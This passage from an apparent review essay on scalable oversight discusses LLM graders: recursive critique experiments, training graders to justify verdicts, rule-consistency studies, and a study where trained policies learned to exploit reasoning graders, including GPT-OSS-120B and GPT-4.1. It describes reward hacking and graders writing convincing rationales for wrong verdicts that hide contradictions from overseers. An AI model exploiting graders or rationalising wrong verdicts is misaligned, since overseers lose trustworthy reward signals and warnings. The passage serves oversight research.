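*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is more optimistic. On math questions from China's college entrance exam, a small Qwen model was right 46.1% of the time. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56.3% of the time. The second gain is equivalent to only four judgments in 128. People at the higher levels also had more material to work from, so the gains may come from combining human and AI opinions rather than from critiques being easier to judge.

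### Better judgment or better justification

Training could make explanations more reliable, but it could also make them more convincing without improving the verdicts. Suppose developers reward the warfarin grader whenever an auditor finds that its rationale supports its verdict. If the grader currently writes "the reply never mentions bleeding" but outputs "true", it could earn the reward either by changing the verdict to "false" or by keeping "true" and writing that the advice to see a doctor covers the risk.

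Only the first change improves the grader's judgment. The second leaves the verdict wrong and removes the contradiction that would have alerted an overseer. It may also be easier to learn, since models are already fairly good at defending a verdict they are given. In Devasier's fact-checking experiment, more than half of the justifications written for an assigned wrong verdict supported that verdict.

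Rewarding correct verdicts as well removes the incentive to defend wrong ones. But a grader that reaches a correct verdict of "false" by a shortcut can still earn full marks by inventing a reason. The usual reply is to check the reasons against an independent reference, as Lai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do, so that an invented reason earns little or nothing.

This is a good answer where references exist. But nobody can write a trustworthy reference for work that people can't check, which is where scalable oversight is most needed. Using a stronger model's reasons instead only moves the problem to that model.

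One experiment shows that a grader's results can depend heavily on what its training holds fixed. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave graders 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The graders judged whether 500 conversations broke any of the rules, both with all the rules together and with each rule in a separate request. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it saw all the rules together.

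With all 57 rules, the overall verdict conflicted with the separate judgments in roughly 40% to 80% of conversations, depending on the grader. But when a grader had to judge every rule and then give an overall verdict in the same response, the two almost always agreed, so checking that response for contradictions would have found almost none.

Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdict agree with separate judgments from an untrained copy, with a penalty for changing its judgments on individual rules instead. The rate of conflict fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its judgments on individual rules, so the training mostly changed the verdicts, as the researchers intended.

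However, the new verdicts weren't necessarily more accurate, and the study had no correct verdicts to compare them with. A conversation counts as a violation if it breaks any rule, so small errors add up. If a grader wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time on each rule, and these errors are independent, it will find at least one in 68% of blameless conversations. Training the overall verdict to agree with these rule-by-rule judgments would make it less accurate.

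Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that rewarding good reasons can also change judgment. Their training method favors well-justified verdicts. After training, the share of reasons containing a conclusion that didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. This measure is close to what the training rewarded, so the drop could reflect better justification without any change in judgment.

Two other tests measured behavior that was less directly tied to the training reward. When the researchers edited an answer to change an important issue, the trained Llama grader updated its assessment of that issue 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% before training. It also kept the same preference in 74% of cases when the two answers swapped places, up from 61%, although its training included no swapped pairs. If the grader had only learned to write better justifications for its verdicts, it probably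 wouldn't have become less sensitive to order. But training on verdicts alone might produce some of the same improvement, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the rationales reflect how the grader decides.

### When the policy learns to exploit the grader

Training a policy tests the grader differently, because the policy learns to write whatever the grader rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders that reason before scoring are more reliable in this setting. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and trained smaller Qwen3 graders to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some by reasoning first and others by giving only a score. They then used each grader to train policies and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses.

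The table gives each grader's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how GPT-OSS-120B rated the policies by the end of training.

| Grader used in training | Agreement | Final rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each question | 0.90 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.86 | High |
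| 8B, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.89 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 0.85 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 0.86 | Low |

Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on the fixed test poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14B graders that gave only a score agreed with it more often than the 4B reasoning grader did, but the policies trained with them learned to earn nearly full marks from them while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of those policies fell. Reasoning alone didn't prevent this, and only the graders that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning produced policies that it rated highly.

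Those high ratings were misleading as well. Liu and colleagues read the answers from one of these policies and found that it had learned to exploit the graders instead of answering well, consistently across more than 100 examples. Rewriting the grading instructions to target the exploit didn't stop it from working on GPT-OSS-120B. The policy also beat a standard competitor about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

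The small graders probably learned GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a small grader could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B. This is a serious problem for using a strong model's reasons as an independent reference, because the reference isn't independent if the same model, or one with similar weaknesses, later judges the result. The policy's success against GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also developed, suggests that switching to another model from the same company may not be enough.

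The study didn't test whether the graders' reasoning contradicted their scores on the exploitative answers, but the reference grader's ratings gave another warning sign. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. A speedup like this is a good time for a person to read some of the highest-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues found the exploit by reading the answers.
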